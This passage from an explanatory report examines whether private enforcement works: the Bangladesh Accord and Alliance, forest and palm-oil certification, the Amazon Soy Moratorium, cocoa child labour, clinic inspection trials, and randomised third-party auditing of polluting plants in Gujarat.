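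For factory owners, the Alliance was much like the Accord. It also inspected buildings, demanded repairs and trained workers, and it suspended 179 factories over its five and a half years. A company-run programme therefore could be strict with suppliers. The main difference was who could hold the companies themselves to account. When the Alliance's term ended, its members were free to leave, and seven of the 29 did not join its successor. Some 30 of the Accord's 220 brands also did not sign its 2018 version. But the Accord has outlived the Alliance by eight years, and Lawler (2026), in *300 apparel brands and retails sign the International Accord*, reported in September that its membership had reached a record.

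IndustriALL, a party to the Accord, draws a stronger conclusion from this history, that binding agreements deliver results where voluntary codes and self-regulation do not. But the Accord differed from the old codes in several ways at once. It used engineers, published their findings, pooled the buyers' orders and bound the brands by contract, and it did so straight after a catastrophe, while governments were also applying pressure. The Alliance also used engineers and pooled orders, which suggests that those two features can get a good deal of repair work done without a union contract. The contract seems to have helped the effort last.

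### What the engineers found and what was left

The RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council now runs the Accord's operations in Bangladesh. By 30 June 2026, its inspectors had recorded 156,325 hazards in the 1,773 factories covered by the agreement and had verified that factories had corrected 81 per cent of these hazards (RMG Sustainability Council, 2026). Because engineers went back to check the repairs, this is a much better measure of safety than the number of audits or certificates.

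Thirteen years after the collapse, about 30,000 hazards still had no verified repair. Later inspections turned up more than 60,000 of all the hazards identified. A building changes as its owner adds machines, wiring and storeys, so a single inspection soon goes out of date.

Other counts are less reliable. IndustriALL's *Legally binding Accord delivers safer workplaces* (2025) reported more than 66,000 inspections, but a year later the federation put the number at over 48,000. Repair counts also don't measure how many deaths the repairs prevented, which is hard to estimate because large collapses are rare and factories outside the scheme differ from those inside it.

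The complaints system is easier to judge, because each case should end in a remedy for a particular worker. By November 2025, workers had filed more than 4,000 safety and health complaints, confidentially or anonymously if they wished. International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* and the statements published with it list remedies including reinstatement, maternity pay and compensation for injuries and deaths. IndustriALL counts 1,831 complaints as successfully resolved, a modest number for 2.5 million workers over more than a decade.

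### From the Accord to a national council

The brands and unions had promised in 2018 to hand the Accord's work to a national body. Meanwhile, factory owners were challenging the Accord's presence in court. On 1 June 2020 the RMG Sustainability Council took over the Accord's staff, equipment and inspections in Bangladesh.

Brands, unions and factory owners jointly govern the council, which is national but not a public regulator. The owners now help run the body that inspects them, a role they did not have in the original agreement. This may make the council more acceptable in Bangladesh and more likely to last, but it also gives the owners a say in how strict the inspections are.

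When the original arrangements were due to expire in August 2021, campaigners insisted that any replacement keep the brands legally liable. The result was the International Accord, initially a 26-month agreement, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Campaigners and labour activists celebrate new Accord on health & safety* (2021). It is still enforceable in the brands' home countries, but arbitration is available only if the company agrees, according to IndustriALL's *The International Accord for Health and Safety*. This removes much of the threat that made the 2013 text unusual.

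Since then the scheme has expanded to Pakistan, but its protections have improved slowly. The International Accord now has 300 brands, which buy about $26 billion of goods a year in total from Bangladesh and Pakistan. In Pakistan, where the Ali Enterprises fire took place, inspections began under a separate agreement in 2023, and engineers had visited 351 factories by March 2026. In Bangladesh, the council was due to widen its complaints system in November 2025 to cover wages, overtime, severance pay and the right to organise. By February 2026 the International Accord had put the expansion on hold, pending a slower rollout. It also acknowledged in April 2026 that hundreds of factories had yet to finish their repairs. The Bangladesh agreement runs out on 31 December 2026, and the brands and unions have had to negotiate its renewal again.

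The state still enforces factory safety. In July 2026 the government's Department of Inspection for Factories and Establishments stopped production at three clothing factories because of concerns about their buildings (Singsit, 2026, *DIFE halts production at three garment factories over safety concerns*). A public inspectorate can close a factory, whereas buyers can only take their orders elsewhere, and the owner may find other customers.

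### Buyers enforcing Bangladesh's own law

The best evidence on whether private enforcement changes conduct comes from an experiment that Boudreau ran with the Alliance in 2017 and 2018 on safety committees in Bangladeshi factories. In July 2013, under heavy foreign pressure, the government amended the labour law to require every factory with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee, with equal numbers of workers and managers. The committee must meet and assess the factory's risks at least once a quarter, investigate accidents and recommend improvements. Factory owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules, then did little to enforce them. *Foreign multinational enforcement of local workplace safety laws in Bangladesh*, from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised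 trials, reports that only 210 of the 1,549 factories that the government itself oversaw had formed a committee in mid-2017.

The rule already existed, and the 29 buyers provided the inspections and the threat of penalties. Boudreau studied 84 of their supplier factories, which had nearly 92,000 workers, and randomly assigned 41 to the Alliance's enforcement programme. The other 43 received it after the study. The Alliance normally introduced its programmes in stages, so the factories did not know they were in an experiment.

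In each of the 41 factories, the Alliance trained four committee members for two days and approved a detailed plan of everything the committee had to do by law. For six months, the factory had to send evidence of each activity within two or three days. Alliance staff followed up by phone, email and visits, some unannounced. A factory that repeatedly failed to send evidence could be suspended and lose all 29 buyers.

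Boudreau's team collected its own data rather than relying on the Alliance's records, which wrongly showed that 13 committees had carried out a risk assessment. The team spent a full day at each factory at the start, after about five months and after about ten. Each time, it interviewed 20 randomly chosen workers and read the committee's minutes. On the two later visits, it also checked the factory floor against a safety list.

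Four factories dropped out, three of them because the Alliance suspended them over building repairs. The results below are for the remaining 80 factories after five months, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely factories normally differ from one another. On a single item, an effect of 0.2 would move an average factory from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

| Index | All factories | Worse-managed half | Better-managed half |
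|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | +0.22 | +0.08 | +0.36 |
| Safety indicators | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.23 |
| Workers' job satisfaction and well-being | −0.15 | −0.27 | −0.03 |

The committees became more active. They met about 50 per cent more often, and 56 per cent of those in the enforced factories had carried out at least one risk assessment, against 15 per cent in the others. Workers were more likely to wear protective equipment and to use machines with proper guards. About 15 per cent fewer workers visited the factory clinic on a given day, although only 62 factories had usable records. Officially recorded injuries rose slightly. Boudreau attributes this to better reporting, since the increase came from minor injuries, but chance could also explain it. She found no sign that factories cut wages or jobs to pay for the improvements, and labour productivity did not fall.

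These gains are small, and the factories remained far from full compliance. The committees did not speed up expensive building repairs. No worker died in any of the 84 factories during the study, so it cannot show whether committees prevent disasters like Rana Plaza. The effect on compliance was just as large three or four months after the close monitoring ended. By then, the effect on safety had shrunk to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the other factories were also improving in preparation for their own turn.

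### Why badly managed factories did not improve

Boudreau split the factories in half by how often managers met with workers about production. In the half that met less often, the programme barely raised compliance or safety, and workers became less satisfied with their jobs. The difference in compliance between the two halves is unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences in safety and job satisfaction are less certain.

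A safety committee depends on workers raising problems, such as a missing machine guard, and on managers taking them seriously, so that other workers learn it is worth speaking up. Workers in the better-managed factories were nearly twice as likely to have reported a safety concern. Where managers were not used to listening, the buyers' threat could get a committee set up but could not create the trust it needed to be useful. Boudreau suggests that workers there may have learned that their employer was unable or unwilling to deal with them fairly, which would explain the fall in satisfaction, though she says her data are not well suited to settling the point. The number of meetings is also a rough measure of management, and well-managed factories differ from others in other ways too.

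If this reading is right, a heavier penalty would not have helped the weaker factories, which needed support with management. J-PAL reports that the Alliance took that view and started a safety training programme for middle managers.

The experiment compared factories with and without the buyers' enforcement under the same weak inspectorate. Private enforcement had some effect where the state did little, so buyers could partly substitute for the state in finding and punishing breaches. The experiment could not test how much more they would have achieved alongside a strong inspectorate, because every factory faced the same weak one. The buyers also relied on the state to make the law, since Parliament had set the duty and the Alliance's action plan was largely a timetable for obeying it.

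The buyers also had power only over their own suppliers. Together the Accord and the Alliance oversaw 60 to 70 per cent of the industry, and the government, with help from the International Labour Organization, was responsible for the rest. In October 2025 at least 16 people died in a fire at a clothing factory and chemical warehouse in Mirpur, a district of Dhaka, where the exits were locked. As far as the International Accord knew, none of its brands had listed the factory as a supplier, so its engineers had no reason to inspect it.

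## Did certification work in forests, farms and clinics?

A clothing brand can inspect the factories it orders from, but a supermarket often can't tell which grower produced its palm oil or timber, because traders mix the output of many suppliers. Certification is meant to let buyers rely on a certifier's checks instead of investigating growers themselves. If buyers pay more for certified goods, or refuse anything else, growers have a reason to meet the certifier's standard even where no official ever visits.

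That is the theory. Testing it is harder than it looks, because the growers who seek certificates are not a random sample.

### Why certified producers look better

In an invented example, a country has 100 forest owners. Fifty are careful and clear 1 per cent of their forest each year. The other fifty are careless and clear 5 per cent. Careful owners already meet most of the standard and can get the certificate cheaply, so 40 of them obtain it, compared with 10 of the careless owners.

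| Forest cleared per year | 50 certified owners | 50 uncertified owners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The certificate changes nothing | 1.8% | 4.2% | 2.4 points |
| The certificate halves clearing by the careless owners who obtain it | 1.3% | 4.2% | 2.9 points |

Even if a certificate changes nothing, certified owners clear less than half as much forest as the others. If the certificate works, it lowers their clearing by 0.5 points, but a simple comparison of the two groups gives a reduction of 2.9 points because of selection bias.

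Researchers usually reduce this bias in two steps. They match certified owners with uncertified ones who were similar beforehand, for example in forest size and distance from a city, and then compare how much each group changed. In the example, the certified owners' rate fell from 1.8 to 1.3 per cent while the others' stayed at 4.2, so the method correctly estimates the effect at 0.5 percentage points. It still fails if an owner was about to change anyway, for example because they finished planting in the year they were certified.

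Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015), in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, reviewed earlier evaluations of forest certificates and found that those that did not correct for selection bias were generally more optimistic. Selection bias can also make a program look less effective than it is, as it did in Responsible Care, where dirtier firms were more likely to join.

### Timber and palm oil

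The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) is a non-profit that campaigners and businesses founded in 1993, after governments at the Rio Earth Summit failed to agree on a treaty against tropical deforestation. Its standard covers workers' and indigenous people's rights as well as trees. Independent bodies audit a forest before certifying it for five years, and inspect it annually during that time. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) runs a similar scheme for oil palm plantations. It bars its growers from planting on primary forest, or other areas of high conservation value, that they had cleared after November 2005. During the years that researchers have studied, however, growers could still clear much logged and degraded forest.

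Blackman and his co-authors studied the FSC in Mexico. *Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests*, by Heilmayr and Lambin, compares the FSC in Chile with two other private schemes. *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, by Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, examines the RSPO. All three studies use satellite data and both steps described above.

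| Study | Comparison group | Period | Effect on clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSC in Mexico (Blackman and colleagues) | Similar uncertified forests | 2001–2012 | None detected |
| Three schemes in Chile (Heilmayr and Lambin) | Similar timber company land outside the schemes | 1986–2011 | 2–23% less natural forest turned into plantation |
| RSPO in Indonesia (Carlson and colleagues) | Similar uncertified plantations | 2001–2015 | 33% less, from 9.8% to 6.6% of remaining forest a year |

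The Mexican case is the most relevant to weak states, because the environment ministry promoted certification there to make up for its own shortage of inspectors. It offered forest communities economic and regulatory incentives to apply. But the early promoters concentrated on forests that were already well run, and the forests in the study lost only about 0.1 per cent of their area each year, so certification had little clearing to prevent. Blackman and colleagues compared 64 certified forests with matched ones, and also looked separately at northern and southern Mexico and at the years just before and after certification. They found no significant effect in any of these analyses. The main estimates suggested slightly more clearing under certification, but they are too imprecise to rule out a reduction of about a quarter.

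The FSC may have improved other things in Mexico, and the corrections that auditors demanded are one clue. Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage (2014), in *Does Forest Certification in Developing Countries Have Environmental Benefits?*, examined 1,162 of them from 35 certified forests. Most were minor and procedural, and they were more often about social, economic and legal questions than about changes on the ground.

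Chile had more forest loss to prevent. Timber companies were replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus, and the land that later joined the private schemes had been losing natural forest at more than twice the rate of central Chile as a whole. Parliament took 15 years to pass a native forest law. Meanwhile, an American campaign group bought advertisements in the *New York Times* asking consumers to demand FSC timber, and the retailer Home Depot brought the campaigners together with the two largest timber companies. In 2003 the companies promised to stop clearing natural forest on their land. Some companies also joined the FSC, and others joined a certification scheme that the industry had developed.

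All of these schemes banned the conversion of natural forest, so a cut of 2 to 23 per cent is far short of what they promised. Part of the shortfall arises because Heilmayr and Lambin compared satellite maps from 1986, 2001 and 2011, and the later period includes years before the promises took effect. They estimate that the schemes saved 3,820 hectares of forest, while owners converted 124,000 hectares on the properties studied. The FSC did best, cutting the yearly rate of conversion by about 0.9 percentage points, against 0.5 for the campaigners' agreement, and the industry's own certificate had the weakest effect. Campaigners had a say in the FSC's rules and none in the industry's, which may explain the difference, but with only three schemes in one country, Heilmayr and Lambin did not claim to have shown this.

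The largest effect was in Indonesia, where the selection problem was also worst. In 2000, forest covered 12 per cent of the plantations that later obtained RSPO certificates and 36 per cent of the others. Companies tended to certify their oldest plantations first, and those had the least forest left. By 2015 certified plantations held less than 1 per cent of the forest remaining on Indonesian palm oil land, so the 33 per cent cut in deforestation spared only 21 square kilometres. Carlson and colleagues found no reliable effect on fires and no effect on peatland clearing, although few certified plantations had much peatland.

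Between 2000 and 2015 the certified growers lost 84 per cent of their forest, about 97 per cent of it before they announced that they would seek a certificate. Carlson and colleagues also matched plantations on their record up to 2003, just before the RSPO existed. In that comparison, the growers who later sought certificates cleared 36 per cent more than their matches in the period four to eight years before certification. The estimated reduction in clearing after certification shrank to 20 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. The growers may have rushed to clear land before the rules applied to them, or they may simply have been at a busier stage of building their plantations. Either way, certified oil comes mostly from land that had already lost its forest.

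Indonesian law made things worse by requiring companies to use all the arable land they leased, including the forested part. A grower who kept the trees standing to satisfy the RSPO risked breaking the terms of the lease.

### Did the clearing move elsewhere?

Certification might push clearing onto other people's land. In Chile, Heilmayr and Lambin compared properties outside the schemes that were within 4 kilometres of a participating property with those further away. Conversion changed by about the same amount in both groups, so they found little sign of displacement to neighbours. Their test would miss clearing that moved further away.

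Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict (2020), in *Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification*, studied the land that supplies palm oil mills in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. They laid a grid of points two kilometres apart over this land, followed the forested points from 2004 to 2016, and compared points surrounded by certified mills with points surrounded by uncertified ones. Outside the certified plantations, certification increased forest clearing by about 46 square kilometres on land that the government had zoned for farming. It reduced clearing by about 49 square kilometres in the state forest estate, where growing oil palm is mostly illegal.

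The most likely reason is that certified mills asked independent growers to prove that their fruit came from legal land. Growers who could not do so lost a customer, and new planting shifted to places where it was allowed. Certification therefore seems to have helped enforce a zoning law that officials were not enforcing well. It complemented the state, since it relied on the government's map to identify legal land. But it saved only a small share of the forest at risk. Kalimantan's palm oil concessions lost 14,432 square kilometres of forest after the first certificate in 2009, and even the most generous estimate of what certification saved, directly and indirectly, is under 2 per cent of that.

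Results elsewhere are no better. A study led by the University of Michigan found no evidence that certifying palm oil protected forests in Guatemala, according to McGill University's *Palm oil plantations and deforestation in Guatemala*.

### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

Brazil's soy traders did without certificates. They agreed among themselves not to buy from anybody who cleared the forest.

Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues (2026), in *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon*, trace the agreement to a Greenpeace campaign that nearly set off a boycott by large buyers, especially in Europe. In 2006 Abiove, the association of Brazil's main soy traders, made a pact with civil society organisations, supported by the environment ministry. Its members agreed not to buy or finance soy grown on Amazon land cleared after a cut-off date, which later became July 2008. Rausch,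 Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, put the traders' share of Amazon soy at about 90 per cent. A farmer the traders turned away had few other places to sell, just as a Bangladeshi factory lost most of its customers at once when the Accord dropped it.

The traders could monitor farms without sending auditors. The pact's working group overlaid maps of soy fields on maps of newly cleared land from PRODES, a satellite programme run by Brazil's National Institute for Space Research. It then used public land registers to match each field to a property. Every trader used the same results, so no company had to build its own tracing system and no farmer could look for a buyer with a laxer one. Taxpayers had paid for the satellite data and the registers, without which the pact would have been far harder to police.

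Before the pact, nearly a third of new Amazon soy fields directly replaced forest. Afterwards that share fell almost to zero, even though the area planted more than tripled, because farmers could expand onto land that others had cleared years earlier. Rausch and colleagues report that over its first ten years the pact cut deforestation by 35 per cent, or 1.8 million hectares, in the parts of the Amazon at risk from soy. The estimate comes from an earlier study that compared changes on land suited to soy with changes on unsuitable land, and made the same comparison in the neighbouring Cerrado savannah, which the pact did not cover. The reduction included land outside soy farms, since cleared land was worth less to speculators once nobody could sell soy from it.

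Although some of the clearing may have moved to the Cerrado, Rausch and colleagues call the pact the most effective voluntary supply-chain policy ever, and that seems plausible. But the pact worked alongside government enforcement in the Amazon, which also improved during these years.

The pact was vulnerable because it was stricter than the law. Brazilian law lets an Amazon farmer clear 20 per cent of a property, while the traders accepted no clearing. In December 2024 Aprosoja, the largest soy farmers' lobby, asked the antitrust agency to investigate the traders as a cartel, according to Mongabay's *Brazilian court restores Amazon soy moratorium for now* (2025). The agency ordered a halt to the pact in August 2025, but a federal court soon suspended the order. The more damaging attack came from Mato Grosso, Brazil's biggest farming state, which had passed a law withdrawing tax incentives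 from the pact's signatories. The Supreme Court at first blocked the law, but in April 2025 it decided to let it go ahead (The Star's *Brazil's Supreme Court deals blow to Amazon 'Soy Moratorium'* (2025)).

The law took effect in January 2026. On 5 January, Abiove announced that it was leaving the Soy Moratorium, along with companies such as Bunge, Cargill and Amaggi, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026). Mato Grosso had raised the cost of staying in the pact, without banning it, until the traders preferred the risk of leaving.

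In its final ruling on 12 August, the Supreme Court declared the pact constitutional and upheld the state laws that penalised companies for joining it, Pessoa reported for the Associated Press in *Contradictions found in Brazil's goal to slow soy production, Amazon deforestation*. The justices also closed every court and antitrust case against the pact, but by then nobody was left in it, as The Brazilian Report's *The Supreme Court saved the Soy Moratorium. The traders had already left* points out. Abiove welcomed the ruling and referred to the pact in the past tense. At the end of November, Garattoni (2026) still described it as abandoned in *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia*.

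Rausch and colleagues expect an extra 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over the next decade, give or take about half that amount. Their figure is for forest actually cleared, whereas the 13 million hectares in the title of Rajão and colleagues' paper is forest at risk. The environmental group WWF helped to fund the forecast, and its Brazilian branch defended the pact in the court case, so the forecast does not come from a neutral source. Rausch and colleagues also checked the farmers' complaint. They found no systematic difference in the prices farmers received inside and outside the pact's area, and only about 60,000 hectares of forest that soy farms could still legally clear. They suspect that much of the opposition came from people who profit from opening up new land.

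Foreign governments may apply some of the pressure instead. In June 2026 the US Trade Representative cited the Mato Grosso law among its reasons for a 25 per cent tariff decision against Brazil, arguing that the law removed companies' incentive to curb deforestation. Such a tariff is a blunt measure because it also affects exporters who have cleared no forest.

### The cocoa industry's promise

Satellites cannot show who is working on a cocoa farm. Ghana and Ivory Coast grow most of the world's cocoa on a very large number of small family farms, where children do some of the most dangerous work, such as using machetes, carrying heavy loads and handling pesticides.

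In June 2001 the US House of Representatives voted to fund a federal label for chocolate made without slave labour. The industry lobbied against it, and the bill went no further after chocolate manufacturers signed a voluntary agreement, the Harkin–Engel Protocol, that September. Under the protocol, which Senator Tom Harkin and Representative Eliot Engel negotiated, the manufacturers promised that by July 2005 an industry-wide system would publicly certify that cocoa had been grown without the worst forms of child labour, a term in international law that covers slavery and hazardous work.

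The industry missed the deadline. It then agreed to have a certification system covering half of the growing areas in the two countries by July 2008, but again fell short of what campaigners and the two lawmakers had expected. In 2010 the parties replaced the certification target with a 70 per cent reduction in the worst forms of child labour by 2020. Nobody was penalised at any stage because the Protocol included no penalties.

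NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, estimated for the US Department of Labor that 1.56 million children were in child labour on cocoa farms in the 2018–19 season, about 790,000 in Ivory Coast and 770,000 in Ghana. Nearly all were doing hazardous work. Among children in farming households in the cocoa areas, the share in cocoa child labour rose from 31 per cent in 2008–09 to 45 per cent in 2018–19.

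These surveys have no comparison group, so they cannot show what would have happened without the Protocol. Cocoa output rose by 62 per cent over the same decade, which drew in more workers of every age. In the second half of the decade the share of children working stopped rising even though output kept growing, and company and government projects may be part of the reason. But the industry had set its own target for reducing child labour, and child labour rose instead. After Congress dropped the label, the companies had much less to fear from missing a deadline. This fits what Short and Toffel found among American plants, which kept their promises less often when they had made them under an explicit threat.

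### Clinics in Tanzania and Kenya

Two randomised trials in East African health care avoid selection bias because the clinics that took part were chosen at random. One tested a private certificate and the other a government inspectorate.

PharmAccess, a Dutch non-profit, developed the SafeCare programme for clinics in poor countries. Assessors score a clinic against a set of standards and certify it at a level from 1 to 5. The clinic then receives an improvement plan, training and mentoring, and can apply for a loan to pay for the improvements. Jessica King and colleagues tested SafeCare in Tanzania and published the results in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2021. In Kenya, Guadalupe Bedoya, Jishnu Das and Amy Dolinger worked with the government on a trial of inspections, which they describe in *Randomized Regulation* (2023).

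| | SafeCare in Tanzania | Inspections in Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 237 private and church-run facilities | 1,348 public and private facilities in 273 local markets |
| Treated facilities | Full programme of assessment, mentoring, training and access to loans | Regular government inspections, with deadlines for repairs and possible closure |
| Comparison group | Facilities that received only an assessment | Markets where inspections stayed as rare as before |
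| Period | About 18 months | About a year |
| Result | No significant effect on treatment or hygiene | Safety scores about 15 per cent higher |

The Tanzanian researchers sent actors to the clinics to pose as patients with complaints such as asthma or suspected tuberculosis. Staff in SafeCare clinics managed 27 per cent of these cases correctly, against roughly 30 per cent in the comparison clinics, a difference that chance could easily produce. Observers also recorded nearly 30,000 moments when staff should have followed a hygiene rule, such as washing their hands. SafeCare staff followed the rule 57 per cent of the time, and staff in the comparison clinics 55 per cent.

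The trial was a demanding test because it used actors to measure what happens to a patient, which matters most and is hardest to change. The comparison clinics had also been assessed, so the trial tested the mentoring, training and loans more than the scoring. Those are the expensive parts of the programme, and they did not change how staff treated people. Clinics lost little by staying at a low level, because patients could rarely tell good care from bad and the assessors had no power to close a clinic.

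Kenyan inspectors used one checklist for public and private clinics, covering items such as licences, equipment, infection control and waste disposal. Clinics with low scores were inspected again sooner, and the worst risked closure. Compliance improved in both sectors. Some patients moved from private clinics to public ones, and people did not pay more or use health care less.

The Kenyan inspections raised clinics' scores on a checklist, but a clinic with a working sink and a valid licence can still miss a case of tuberculosis. SafeCare might have raised such a score too, so the trial doesn't show that inspection is better for patients than certification. It does show that an African government can make clinics obey minimum rules within about a year if it visits regularly and its threats are believable. The inspections also covered every clinic in the chosen markets, whether or not its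 owner wanted a visit, including unlicensed ones that would never have applied for a certificate.

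## When do paid auditors tell the truth?

A Kenyan inspector's salary does not depend on the score a clinic gets, but companies usually choose and pay the private auditors and certifiers who examine them, and can hire others the next year. Auditors who report a breach may therefore lose the client. They can also save money by skipping the measurements, and a client who only wants a clean report has no reason to complain.

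The best evidence on how audits are affected when the audited company pays for them comes from Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). In 1996 Gujarat's High Court had ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, takes air and water samples, and reports to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their accreditation every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for a false report.

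Audit prices suggest that the rules did not work. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a full audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the sampling. The board thought the reports were too unreliable to act on and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board did not follow up on them, and lost.

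### The Gujarat experiment

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to have such an audit. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one, which changed four things in 2009 and 2010.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool of money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
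3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, at the same spot and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not when one would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

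Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Regulators are more likely to notice a plant that breaks the limit, and auditors tended to record figures just below it. The table gives the share of particle readings from boiler smoke that fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit.

| Readings just under the limit | Old system | New system |
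|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7 per cent of plants as over the limit for these particles, while the back-checks found 59 per cent. Across all pollutants, 56 per cent of the old-system readings met the standard, and auditors falsely reported another 29 per cent as meeting it. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

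Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their reports showed compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system. The reform therefore did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors. The higher fee does not explain the difference either. It was about 21,000 rupees more than the old one, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the samples properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs.

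About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted on average 0.21 standard deviations less than the others, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* converts to a 28 per cent cut in emissions. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The average effect shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the readings from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

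### The regulator behind the auditors

The experiment tested the four changes as one package because 473 plants were too few to test each separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the figures. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains good for business even when somebody checks the readings. The pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, just when the bonus began, which is some evidence about the effect of the bonus alone. But the bonus wasn't assigned at random, so something else may have changed at the same time.

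The other limit matters more for countries without a regulator. Honest audits raised the chance of discovery, but the penalty came from the state. Gujarat's board was short of reliable information, but it was willing to punish. In the year before the experiment, about 10 per cent of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, and in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. This matches the clean-up, in which the dirtiest plants improved and those slightly over the limit did not. The state also made plants accept an auditor they had not chosen. Even so, 28 per cent of the plants filed no audit report in 2009, and 33 per cent filed none in 2010.

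Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They warn that the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors over time. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that gives auditors and officials no say in who audits whom.

Ten years later India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national Environment Audit Rules, which also call for random assignment. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, although fees were one of the problems the Gujarat reform had to fix. They also let auditors take work assigned by the company they audit, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises unclear lines of authority and weak transparency. The ministry presents the audits as a supplement to official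 inspections, not a substitute for the state, and where an auditor and an official disagree, the official's report is final.

### Who finds fewer violations

Regulators usually don't read the reports of auditors who check whether factories follow brands' codes of conduct. Short and colleagues studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, conducted between 2004 and 2009 by one of the world's largest social auditing companies. They compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain the results. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

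When the factory or its agent paid for the audit, the auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations than when the buyer paid. They reported 4 per cent fewer if someone on the team had audited the factory before. They reported about one more violation for every seven training courses that the best-trained team member had taken. All-male teams found fewer violations than all-female or mixed ones, perhaps because most of the workers are women and talk more openly to other women. Surprise visits found slightly more violations than announced ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

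An 8 per cent difference is small next to the false reporting in Gujarat. Part of the reason may be that the buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so even a factory that paid could not easily shop for a lenient auditor. The study also had no back-checks, so it can show that some audits found less than others, but not whether every team missed the same problem, such as a locked door.

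Human Rights Watch quotes a finding that brands required the factory to pay the auditors in nearly half of the cases examined, at $645 to $3,700 per audit.

### Factories that deceive the auditor

An independent auditor can still be fooled. Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour relations scholar at Cornell University, and his colleagues spent two years persuading clothing companies and suppliers to share their audit records in return for anonymity. The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working* reports that about 45 per cent of the 40,458 audits they studied rested on falsified or unreliable information, and in China and India the share was more than half. The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones, so a brand that trusted every audit would have overestimated how well its suppliers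 treated workers. In one case the same firm audited the same supplier twice in the same period and reached very different conclusions.

Factories keep double books, coach workers on what to say and hide children who work there illegally, according to Human Rights Watch. A Bureau of Labor Statistics review of Kuruvilla's 2021 book describes consultants in China whose business is helping factories pass audits. Tougher enforcement encourages this deception. Transparentem's *Audit Deception* points out that a supplier can lose its buyer over a bad result, which gives it a strong reason to cheat. In the company's calculation, a larger loss L also makes it worth spending more to lower p, the chance of discovery. Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would do little about false payslips. Skilled auditors might do more, and the auditing company's courses included training in how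 to spot a doctored payroll.

Kuruvilla's team concluded that the law may need to require companies to check their supply chains, and that workers and unions, who know the real hours, should have a bigger part in those checks. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes Cheating Workers* (2025) warns that such laws, including the European Union's due diligence directive, could entrench social auditing instead. A law that companies can satisfy by buying an audit gives unreliable auditors more customers.

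### Does a good name keep auditors honest?

Defenders of private auditing reasonably reply that an auditor who works for many clients over many years has a reputation to protect. Its signature is worth paying for only as long as people believe it, so one exposed lie could cost it more than any single client is worth. This works only if somebody finds out about the lie and the people who pay the auditor care.

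The back-checks in Gujarat allow a direct test because they measured how accurate each auditor was. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports these measurements for 17 audit firms that plants had hired under the old system. Fifteen of them reported less pollution, on average, than the back-checks found, although the gap was too large to be explained by chance for only seven. The other two were about right. The market had not driven out the dishonest firms, but a few accurate ones had survived.

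More accurate firms seem to have earned more. A firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy got about 12 per cent more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few firms the difference could be due to chance. Plants that hired the more accurate firm were also about 22 per cent less likely to face a costly penalty. Duflo and colleagues think that cleaner plants hired honest auditors to show the regulator that they had nothing to hide. The head of the board said the board could tell good auditors from bad ones.

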